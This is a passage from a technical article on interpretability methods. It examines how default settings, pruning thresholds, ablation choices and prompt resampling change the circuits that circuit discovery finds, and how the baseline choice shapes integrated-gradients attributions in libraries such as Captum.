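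circuit-tracer sets more on the user's behalf. Anthropic credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who built it as Anthropic Fellows. It works with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate feedforward blocks and, like SAEs, have a dictionary of latents. For one prompt, it calculates the direct effect of every active latent and input token on later latents and on the output, then prunes the resulting graph. The command-line tool requires only a prompt, a set of transcoders and a place to save the result. There is no corrupted prompt, so the graph can include latents that would be just as active for any city or any name.

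The package that pip installs comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the original code. The page for its version 0.5.0, *circuit-tracer*, lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| node_threshold | 0.8 | Keeps the nodes that together carry 80% of the influence |
| edge_threshold | 0.98 | Does the same for edges, at 98% |
| max_n_logits | 10 | Explains at most ten possible next tokens |
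| desired_logit_prob | 0.95 | Stops adding next tokens once they cover 95% of the probability |
| max_feature_nodes | 7,500 | Limits the number of latents in the graph |

Unlike ACDC's τ, the pruning thresholds set the cumulative share of influence to keep. If five nodes carry 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence, a threshold of 0.8 keeps three and 0.9 keeps four. If 1,000 nodes carry equal shares, 0.8 keeps 800. A node with the same influence can therefore be kept in one graph and pruned from another, depending on how the remaining influence is distributed.

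The next-token settings determine what the graph explains. By default, it explains why the model's most likely next tokens are likely, not why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Users can choose other targets, and one of the library's demonstration notebooks shows how. One copy of the *circuit-tracer* README gives a default limit of 7,500 latents, but another gives all latents as the default. Two people who run the same command on a long prompt with different copies of the tool could therefore prune different graphs.

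The tool can save the raw graph before pruning, so trying other thresholds takes little extra computation. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one raw graph under several configurations, records how often each edge survives and keeps only the edges that survive every time. This protects against relying on one poorly chosen threshold, but it can't recover a latent missing from the raw graph, and the researcher still chooses which configurations to include.

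### Fixing the settings to compare methods

If every study tests circuits in its own way, nobody can tell whether a new search method is better or merely had an easier test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a benchmark that holds the test constant. It covers four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, and the test always ablates with activations from that counterpart. The score is based on logit difference:

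f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

m(C) is the circuit's logit difference, m(N) is the full model's, and m(∅) is the result of ablating everything. To avoid depending on one threshold, the benchmark tests ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One summary score is the area under f, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other, called CMD, is the area between f and 1. It rewards circuits that behave like the model, including where the model does badly, and zero is the best result.

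Averaging over circuit sizes replaces the threshold with a weighting. Both areas give equal weight to equal ranges of size, so half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the edges. If one method's circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.014, which is close to perfect. Yet Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, the range in which this method goes from recovering nothing to recovering everything. A researcher who wants small circuits should look at f for those sizes as well as at the total.

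The benchmark also compares circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, counting each node as all of its outgoing edges. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it selected nodes and 0.03 when it selected edges. Mueller and colleagues attribute the weakness of node circuits largely to this counting rule. A different rule could narrow the gap.

The fixed ablation has the clearest effect on the results. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three replacement values during the search and kept the test the same. They also ran it on a model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. The last column gives the score for recovering that circuit's edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

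| Replacement during the search | CMD, names, GPT-2 small | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Searching with corrupted prompts gives the best CMD in every comparison. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the search then resembles the test and targets the same contrast between prompts. On the known circuit, corrupted prompts rank last, but this is one artificial model and the differences are small, so the result doesn't show that the mean is a better replacement. The CMD ranking doesn't show that corrupted prompts are better either, because the test itself uses them. The optimal constants were also at a disadvantage because Mueller and colleagues fitted them before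 the search, instead of together with the circuit, to save computation.

Researchers have since used the benchmark for a shared competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions. Both strategies make a circuit depend less on any single search run, but the competition still used the benchmark's one fixed ablation.

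## How far conclusions move when several settings vary

Researchers can use a benchmark with one fixed ablation to compare search methods, but not to measure how much a circuit depends on that ablation. Miller and colleagues changed one setting of a faithfulness test at a time. Settings can also interact, so a fuller check would run every specification, meaning every complete combination of settings. Seven settings with three options each give 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications.

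### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists have the same problem with ordinary statistics. Before analysing raw data, a researcher decides which participants to exclude and how to transform and code their answers, and several options are often reasonable. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running the analysis on every reasonable version of the data and reporting all the results, which they called multiverse analysis. They used the effect of fertility on religiosity and political attitudes to show that analysing a single version of the data can mislead. Specification curve analysis (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) is a similar method that sorts the results by size and displays the choices behind each one.

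*Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) describes such choices as often defensible but seldom backed by strong theory. The factor of 3 in Meng and colleagues' noise fits that description.

A badly chosen multiverse can make a result look less certain than it is. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) discusses an analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas with 3.6 billion combinations of decisions. Auspurg criticised it for overstating the uncertainty, because most of the combinations were inferior. *Making Uncertainty Visible* advises researchers to leave out nonsensical and redundant combinations.

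In circuit search, two sensible options can answer different questions, as zero and resample ablation do in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer. Both resulting circuits can be right, so the difference between them doesn't reflect uncertainty about a single fact. A fair multiverse analysis of a circuit would include only specifications that address the same question, and researchers may disagree about which ones do.

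### Resampling prompts and changing settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when the prompts or settings vary. They ran EAP, EAP-IG and two variants on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the name, year and subject-verb agreement tasks. They kept the EAP-IG library's default hyperparameters except for the settings they deliberately varied.

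They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 50/150 = 0.33. A difference in size limits the index, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit has an index of only 0.1.

Méloux and colleagues tested the effect of the prompts alone by drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and running the search on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 across models and tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8, over at least 100 such samples, before calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task they list, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reaches that level.

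These figures need some caution. When Méloux and colleagues generated fresh prompts instead of redrawing existing ones, the average overlap was 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799. For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was 0.39 with redrawn prompts and 0.86 with fresh ones, while the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's fell from 66% to 15%. Fresh prompts should change the data at least as much as redrawing old ones does, so the two experiments probably differ in something else as well.

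Some of the instability comes from the method of estimation. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise: if the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size is harmless for an edge well above the cut-off, but it can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

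Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG, substantially reduces the variation between batches of prompts. They don't think better estimation can remove the variation caused by rephrasing prompts, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.8 under paraphrase, which suggests a smaller effect, perhaps because their paraphrases changed the template less.

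Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed also changed the circuits. The next table shows this for the year task in the instruction-trained Llama model. Overlap is measured against the median circuit of the set, shown in the first row. The number of shared edges is calculated from the circuit sizes and the overlap. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

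| Method | Combining scores over prompts | Replacement | Edges | Edges shared with first row | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Gradient at clean and corrupted inputs only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 20% |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
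| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |

Méloux and colleagues highlight the overlap of 0.086, which they got by changing both the ablation's replacement value and the way scores are combined. The replacement value contributes little of the disagreement. Changing it alone gives a smaller circuit that lies wholly inside the first one, as the second row shows. Then taking the median instead of the sum gives a circuit that shares only three edges with the first. A researcher who read only the 0.086 figure could easily attribute the disagreement to the replacement value.

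Five of the other six circuits have almost the same error as the first, including the one that shares three edges with it. These circuits may be interchangeable, or they may all add little to what the model does with every edge ablated. The second reading is plausible because, on the name task, five of the seven circuits each disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, even though they ranged from 3 to 12 edges. Testing an empty circuit would help tell the two readings apart. If it had the same error, the low overlap would be between circuits that explain very little.

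Méloux and colleagues also varied the resampling, the combination of scores, the intervention, the estimator and the pruning together, on the year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, so more than 98% were always left out. The circuits varied much more in which of the 464 edges they included. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 91.5%. Parekh proposes showing this variation by reporting circuits with separate core, contingent and noise parts.

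### From circuits to written conclusions

Two circuits can share few edges and still lead a researcher to the same conclusion. A single-author preprint from August 2026 tested this by turning each circuit into a written statement. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions, and the author asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they used the same tool with different defensible settings.

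The preregistered design varied seven settings, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and each option came from a published implementation. The author ran all 15,840 specifications on the name task in GPT-2 small. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a structured statement that included the circuit's size class and the band of layers it occupies.

Of these specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of them chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the total. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The evaluation metric influenced the statement more than any other setting, but 59.4% of pairs still gave different statements when the metric was fixed.

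Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the figure much further, to 27.5%. Size wasn't one of the seven settings. A threshold rule set it for each specification, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The table gives the share of pairs with different statements at each size, with circuits of randomly chosen edges for comparison.

| Edges | Specifications | Different statements, discovered circuits | Different statements, random circuits |
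|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are zero because circuits that large include all 156 attention heads and feedforward blocks in GPT-2 small, so the program can produce only one statement. Excluding these two sizes, about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagree. Overall, random circuits disagree more than discovered ones (42.3% against 27.5%), which shows that the searches find some real structure. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits disagree more, because random edges already touch nearly every component.

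The wide range of sizes also explains most of the 73.2%. About four fifths of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes, and by the table's figures roughly 85% of those pairs give different statements. Size differences explain the median overlap of 4% as well. In nearly half of all pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller.

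A setting can greatly change the size of a circuit without changing the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion reports a circuit's size class, and one class runs from 100 to 500 edges. A setting that enlarges a circuit from 150 to 450 edges leaves it in the same class, while one that enlarges it from 480 to 520 moves it into the next. A setting can also change the conclusion by moving a circuit to other layers, even if it adds no edges. The setting with the largest effect on the number of edges therefore may not have the largest effect on the conclusion.

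### How much weight the preprint can bear

The 73.2% depends on a program that the author designed. If the statement said only that the circuit contains attention heads, almost every specification would agree, and if it listed every edge, almost none would. The author also tried a coarser statement that leaves out size. Among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, so the size classes don't account for all the instability.

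More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no statement. The author set the discard rule in advance, but it removed more specifications for some metrics than for others, so the metrics are unevenly represented among those that remain. One of the seven discovery objectives in the library's documentation didn't run on the library's standard task.

A third of the surviving circuits have only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, which is close to chance if an answer counts as correct when the circuit ranks the correct name above the other one. Disagreement among circuits that barely perform the task is weak evidence about how GPT-2 small performs it, although it does show that the procedure can produce authoritative-looking statements from such circuits.

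The 73.2% isn't necessarily a lower bound for the full range of defensible choices. The author considers it one because the library lacks options such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation, but adding specifications could lower the figure if the new ones mostly agreed with the most common statement.

The results cover one model and one task. The author had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with 924 combinations of settings, but had not run it when reporting these results. Larger models have more layers and components that a statement must distinguish between, so it's hard to predict whether the figure would rise or fall.

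### A rule for accepting a statement

The author also proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is stable enough to file. The provider lists the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for every option, and publishes the code that turns circuits into statements. The code has to be deterministic, which excludes using a language model for this step. If n_c of the N specifications give statement c, the most common statement is acceptable when

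max_c (n_c / N) ≥ 1 − α

The tolerance α is the largest share of specifications allowed to disagree. With α = 0.05, at least 95% must agree. In the experiment, 41.1% of specifications agreed on the most common statement, so it would pass only if α were at least 0.589. The provider must also report the share of disagreeing pairs and how many specifications failed under each option.

A regulator can apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct, but a provider can manipulate the result through its choice of specifications. Suppose 40 specifications support a statement and 10 contradict it, for an agreement of 80%. Adding 150 minor variations of the supporting specifications raises the agreement to 190/200 = 95%. Requiring a citation for each option makes such padding harder, but a large literature can supply many near-duplicates. Conversely, as Auspurg's objection suggests, a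 list full of inferior options could make a sound statement fail. Even when the list is honest and the statement passes, the result shows only that the specifications agree, and they could all share the same error.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Low overlap matters less if different circuits are versions of the same mechanism. In an OR gate, for example, either branch is enough to produce the output, so a search can keep either one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on a copying task. The model is given a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for an unrelated word, and should predict "D".

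One study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band, and a fifth mixed the bands. Each search was repeated on three separate draws of prompts, giving 75 circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits looked as if they specifically processed rare or common words.

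Bayat Makou and colleagues then started from the edges that all five conditions shared and added those specific to one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, using the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing when only the edges shared by all five were used. When the researchers copied a late activation from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in these models. Copying within a band worked equally well.

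To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two abilities used different components. Circuits for the same ability overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different abilities by 0.211. Edges specific to one ability did not help with the other.

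This is good evidence that low overlap alone doesn't establish different mechanisms. But Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the prompts, while the August preprint varied the analysis. Their comparison of search methods is less reassuring. In the largest model, EAP-IG's circuits had 2% accuracy and ACDC's had 88% with the same number of edges, so the choice of algorithm determined whether the circuit worked.

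Accuracy also depended heavily on how a circuit was tested. In the largest model, keeping all outgoing connections of every component in the shared core, instead of only the edges ACDC selected, raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. The ablation type also affected the evidence for specialisation. With resample ablation, edges specific to a band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than they helped other bands, a statistically significant difference. Zero ablation removed this advantage, but it also reduced accuracy to near chance in the larger models, leaving little for the test to measure.

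The author of the preprint addressed the objection by checking whether circuits answered the same prompts correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them even with unrelated errors, and kappa would be 0. In the experiment, kappa was 0.015, and at most 0.047 at any single size. The circuits made their mistakes on different prompts, so the author concludes that they are not interchangeable.

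The same correction weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' supporting results. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models. The circuits' average accuracies in those models ranged from 88% to 96%, and at those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79–92% of prompts. Their case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the transferred edges and the copied activations, which are stronger tests.

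A kappa near zero doesn't prove several mechanisms exist either. If two searches each cut different useful edges from the same mechanism, their circuits could fail on different prompts. A researcher could test for this by adding the edges that only one specification selected to the edges that all specifications share, then checking whether the added edges help on the prompts where another specification's circuit fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar test across word frequencies, but the preprint did not include one across settings.

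### What one shared default would change

If every analyst in the preprint's experiment had used the same metric, two of them would still have written different statements more than half of the time. A shared rule for circuit size might have reduced disagreement more, although the author didn't test one. The rule would also have to suit the question, because one that always returned 10,000 edges would make the analysts agree perfectly on a useless statement.

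If every setting were fixed, analysts who use the same prompts would agree almost completely, but the circuit would still change when the prompts did. Méloux and colleagues got their average overlap of 0.561 by redrawing only the prompts, with the EAP-IG library's default hyperparameters held constant. Agreement that comes from a shared default also adds little support for a finding. If ten studies all use the same default metric, all ten could miss whatever that metric doesn't measure.

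The options that Méloux and colleagues tested, like those in the preprint, came from published methods and include many that no library uses as its default. The figures are therefore closer to an estimate of how different a user's result could have been if the library's developers had chosen other published options than to a measure of how often ordinary users disagree. A user can't see that difference from a single run. Results probably vary less among users who leave most settings alone than among these specifications.

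A researcher who can't run thousands of specifications can still vary the settings most likely to matter for the claim. For a claim about which layers a circuit occupies, that means repeating the search with a second metric and at several circuit sizes, with fresh prompts each time. If the layers change, the researcher should report the settings as part of the finding.

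## Feature attribution: the baseline in integrated gradients

Feature attribution involves fewer settings than a circuit search, but one of them, the baseline, determines what the scores mean.

### How integrated gradients works

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to an input, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

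Integrated gradients avoids this by following the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, along which every feature covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. The score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 from baseline to input gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

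This is the rule behind Captum's convergence delta, known as completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 interpolation points usually brought the total within 5% of that difference, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total.

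Other paths between the same two points also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight one partly because it gives equal scores to two features that have the same values and play the same role in the function. They argued that no other path method always does this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness under four revised sets of axioms. These axioms govern how to divide the change in output once the researcher has a baseline, but they don't help the researcher choose one.

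### Three baselines for one function

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. On the path from (0, 0), x₂ averages 1.5 and x₁ averages 1, so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. Two other baselines give different scores:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
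| (2, 0) | 0 × 1.5 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The baseline determines whether x₁ receives the same attribution as x₂, none, or two thirds as much. The attributions in every row add up to the correct total, so completeness can't determine which baseline to use.

Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output itself. This rules out (1, 1) but allows (0, 0) and (2, 0), the two baselines whose attributions differ most. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. If a researcher used a picture of a microscope as the baseline, altered slightly so that the model's score for "elephant" is zero, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

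### What the libraries supply

Alibi, another attribution library, also uses zero if the user doesn't give a baseline, and its other defaults match Captum's:

| Library | Default baseline | Steps | Rule for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 0 | 50 | Gauss-Legendre |
| Alibi | 0 | 50 | Gauss-Legendre |
| Xplique | 0 | 50 | Trapezoidal |

Captum calculates the gap in completeness only if the user sets return_convergence_delta=True. The default is False, so a user who accepts every default gets scores without the check that the method's inventors recommend. Xplique accepts only a single number as its baseline and applies it to every feature, so a user can't use this argument to set each table column's baseline to that column's average. Captum and Alibi also accept a different value for each feature.

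An example in Captum's guide shows an effect of the default baseline, although the guide doesn't comment on it. A small network takes forty inputs with the values 0 to 39, and the code gives no baseline, so Captum uses zero. The first input, whose value is 0, gets a score of 0.0000. It would get this score whatever the network did with it, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. The completeness gap is about 0.0001, so the calculation is accurate.

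Seldon, the company behind Alibi, warns users about this problem in *IntegratedGradients*, using the example of a model that classifies photos as day or night. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, although the model probably uses dark pixels to recognise night. Users who call the function without reading the warning still get the zero baseline by default.

### What zero stands for

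For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline. This matches a zero baseline only if the model takes raw pixel values. Many models instead expect normalised images, which the code produces by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing the result by a standard deviation. If every colour channel has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a black pixel becomes −2 in each channel, and zero represents mid-grey. Two researchers who both leave the baseline at zero can therefore be using different baseline images.

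In tabular data, the meaning of a zero baseline can differ between columns. For the number of missed loan payments, zero means none were missed, which is a natural starting point. For blood sugar, zero is a fatal level. If an analyst standardises the blood sugar column, zero becomes the average level, so a patient whose blood sugar is exactly average gets an attribution of zero for it.

An average may also describe a case that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solution circles two separate lobes. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables look unimportant near the centre. The paper describes an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question explicit, but warns that a baseline that never occurs physically may be a problem for a trained model.

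For text, integrated gradients works on token embeddings, because one can't take a gradient with respect to a word. A zero baseline is then a vector of zeros, which generally isn't the embedding of any token. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the choice because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and the zero vector is the shortest possible.

The argument is weaker for models such as Llama and Gemma. RMSNorm rescales each embedding to a standard size before the first attention layer. Halving an embedding therefore leaves that layer's input almost unchanged, although the shorter vector remains in the residual stream. Much of the change in output may occur on a short stretch of the path near zero, and a sum with few steps could miss part of it.

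Zero in the data can also differ from zero in the embedding. *Beyond Attention* (2026) studies a transformer whose input is the bacteria in a person's gut. Each token is the sum of one vector for the species and another for its abundance, and the model has learned a vector for "zero abundance". An all-zero token would remove the species as well as the amount. The study's baseline keeps the species vector and replaces the abundance vector with the one for zero abundance, so the scores measure how the model's output changes when a known species goes from absent to its measured amount.

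### Black pixels and four alternatives

For a longer discussion, Seldon refers readers to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which examines these choices in an image classifier. With a black baseline, the attribution map for a photo of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, the map leaves out parts of that colour instead. Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives, and each has a drawback.

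| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel as far from its own value as the valid range allows | Contains a lot of information about the original image |
| Blurred | Blur the original image | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel at random | Leaves out pixels that happen to match the noise |
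| Training data | Average the scores over many training images | Needs more samples for an accurate result |

The last method is called expected gradients. Under its completeness rule, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output over the baselines. A black pixel in the input can still get credit if that pixel is bright in some of the training images. But the researcher has to choose the set of images, and a set of only night photos would bring back much of the original problem.

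Sturmfels and colleagues then tried to rank the baselines. Using 1,000 correctly classified images, they removed the pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the logit of the right class fell. Averaging over training data and using uniform noise both did well. When they instead removed the region around the centre of the scores, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the objects were usually in the middle of the picture.

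The comparison does not identify a best baseline, because its test has to replace each removed pixel with something. It used an average or a blurred value, and either choice assumes what a missing pixel looks like. Neighbouring pixels also reveal much of what was removed, and the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. The comparison used 500 samples for every baseline, although a single fixed baseline needs fewer samples than an average over many baselines.

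Judging the maps by eye can also mislead. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a dataset of handwritten digits in which the top left corner of each image encodes the correct label. A network trained on it is more than 99% accurate. A simple edge detector produces a convincing map because it outlines the digit, even though the network relies on the corner.

### When the test uses a baseline too

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement value affects the results of such tests even for linear models. The deletion test replaces pixels in order of their attribution scores, and the method that makes the output fall fastest ranks highest. Integrated gradients is among the methods that achieve the best possible result when the replacement is zero, but other methods achieve it when the replacement is uniform noise.

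This can happen in a model with two input pixels, f(a, b) = 4a + 2b. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, setting a to zero (black) lowers the output by 2.4, and setting b to zero lowers it by 1.8. Replacing each pixel with mid-grey (0.5) instead lowers the output by 0.4 for a and 0.8 for b, so b should rank first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks a first, which is correct when the deletion test replaces pixels with black and wrong when it replaces them with grey. A researcher who uses a deletion test to choose a baseline is therefore partly selecting for similarity to the test's replacement value, as happened with ablation types in the circuit benchmark.

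The choice of baseline can also determine which attribution method looks best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares integrated gradients (IG) with two methods that follow other paths, GIG and its own SIG. The comparison uses 500 ImageNet photos and DiffID scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
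| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| GIG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| SIG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

Using the blurred copy as the baseline almost doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. SIG has the highest score of the three methods with the zero image and the blurred copy, and GIG has the highest with the average colour. Integrated gradients comes last with the zero image and the average colour but second with the blurred copy. A paper that compared the three methods only at the default of zero would greatly overstate how far integrated gradients lags behind.

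### The case for a zero default

A fixed default makes results easier to compare. If two people run the same model on the same preprocessed input and leave the baseline at zero, they get the same scores. With expected gradients, they would also need to use the same dataset and, for an exact match, the same random samples. A zero baseline takes no effort to supply, and it works for private models whose training data the user can't see.

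In some data, zero means absence. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a target such as a protein. The network's inputs describe atoms and pairs of atoms, and the baseline sets all these descriptions to zero. For one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. These percentages are easy to interpret because the baseline contains no atoms.

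Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend a zero baseline for images too. They argue that people implicitly describe a picture relative to black, just as they give a car's speed relative to the road. They concede that a black image doesn't produce an empty output, since DETR, an object detection model, still returns boxes and class scores for one. They therefore treat those outputs as the zero point and explain only the change from them.

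Their comparison with a car's speed supports having an agreed convention, but it doesn't show that black contains no information for a particular model. Black does carry information for a model that recognises night photos, for example. So zero is a reasonable default for counts, indicators and images in which dark areas carry little meaning, provided the user knows what zero represents after preprocessing. For other data, Kokhlikyan and colleagues were right to ask users to choose, and making the baseline a required argument would have ensured that they did.

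### Baselines for language models

According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a language model that predicts the next token has no input that represents missing information, because training never teaches it to treat a zero embedding or a padding token that way. The paper's own model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. Its mask token's embedding therefore represents a missing word, and the paper uses it as the baseline. However, the points between the mask and a word are blends of two embeddings, which ordinary training on masked text doesn't include.

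A mask isn't always the best baseline for a model trained with masks. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used Captum to compare four baselines on BERTAgent, a model that scores how strongly a text expresses goals and the ability to reach them. BERTAgent is based on RoBERTa, which learned from masked text. The baselines replaced each word with zeros, the mask embedding, the padding embedding or the average embedding, but kept the markers at the start and end of the text.

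Aghababaei and colleagues tested the baselines on 4,735 short texts, including tweets and film reviews. They removed the highest-scoring words to see how much the output changed, then kept only those words to see how well they preserved it. The choice of baseline made little difference overall. Zero, padding and the average were practically equal, while the mask was consistently worse, by a statistically significant margin. RoBERTa learned to fill in occasional masks among real words, which may explain why a text made entirely of masks was a poor baseline.

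They chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output for it was usually closest to zero. They also varied the number of steps from 50 to 1,000. The tests on removed and kept words gave almost identical results across this range, but the completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps. Captum's default of 50 would therefore have been enough to rank the words, but less suitable for reporting how much each contributed. The method took 0.45 seconds per text for very short tweets, so repeating it with another baseline adds little time.

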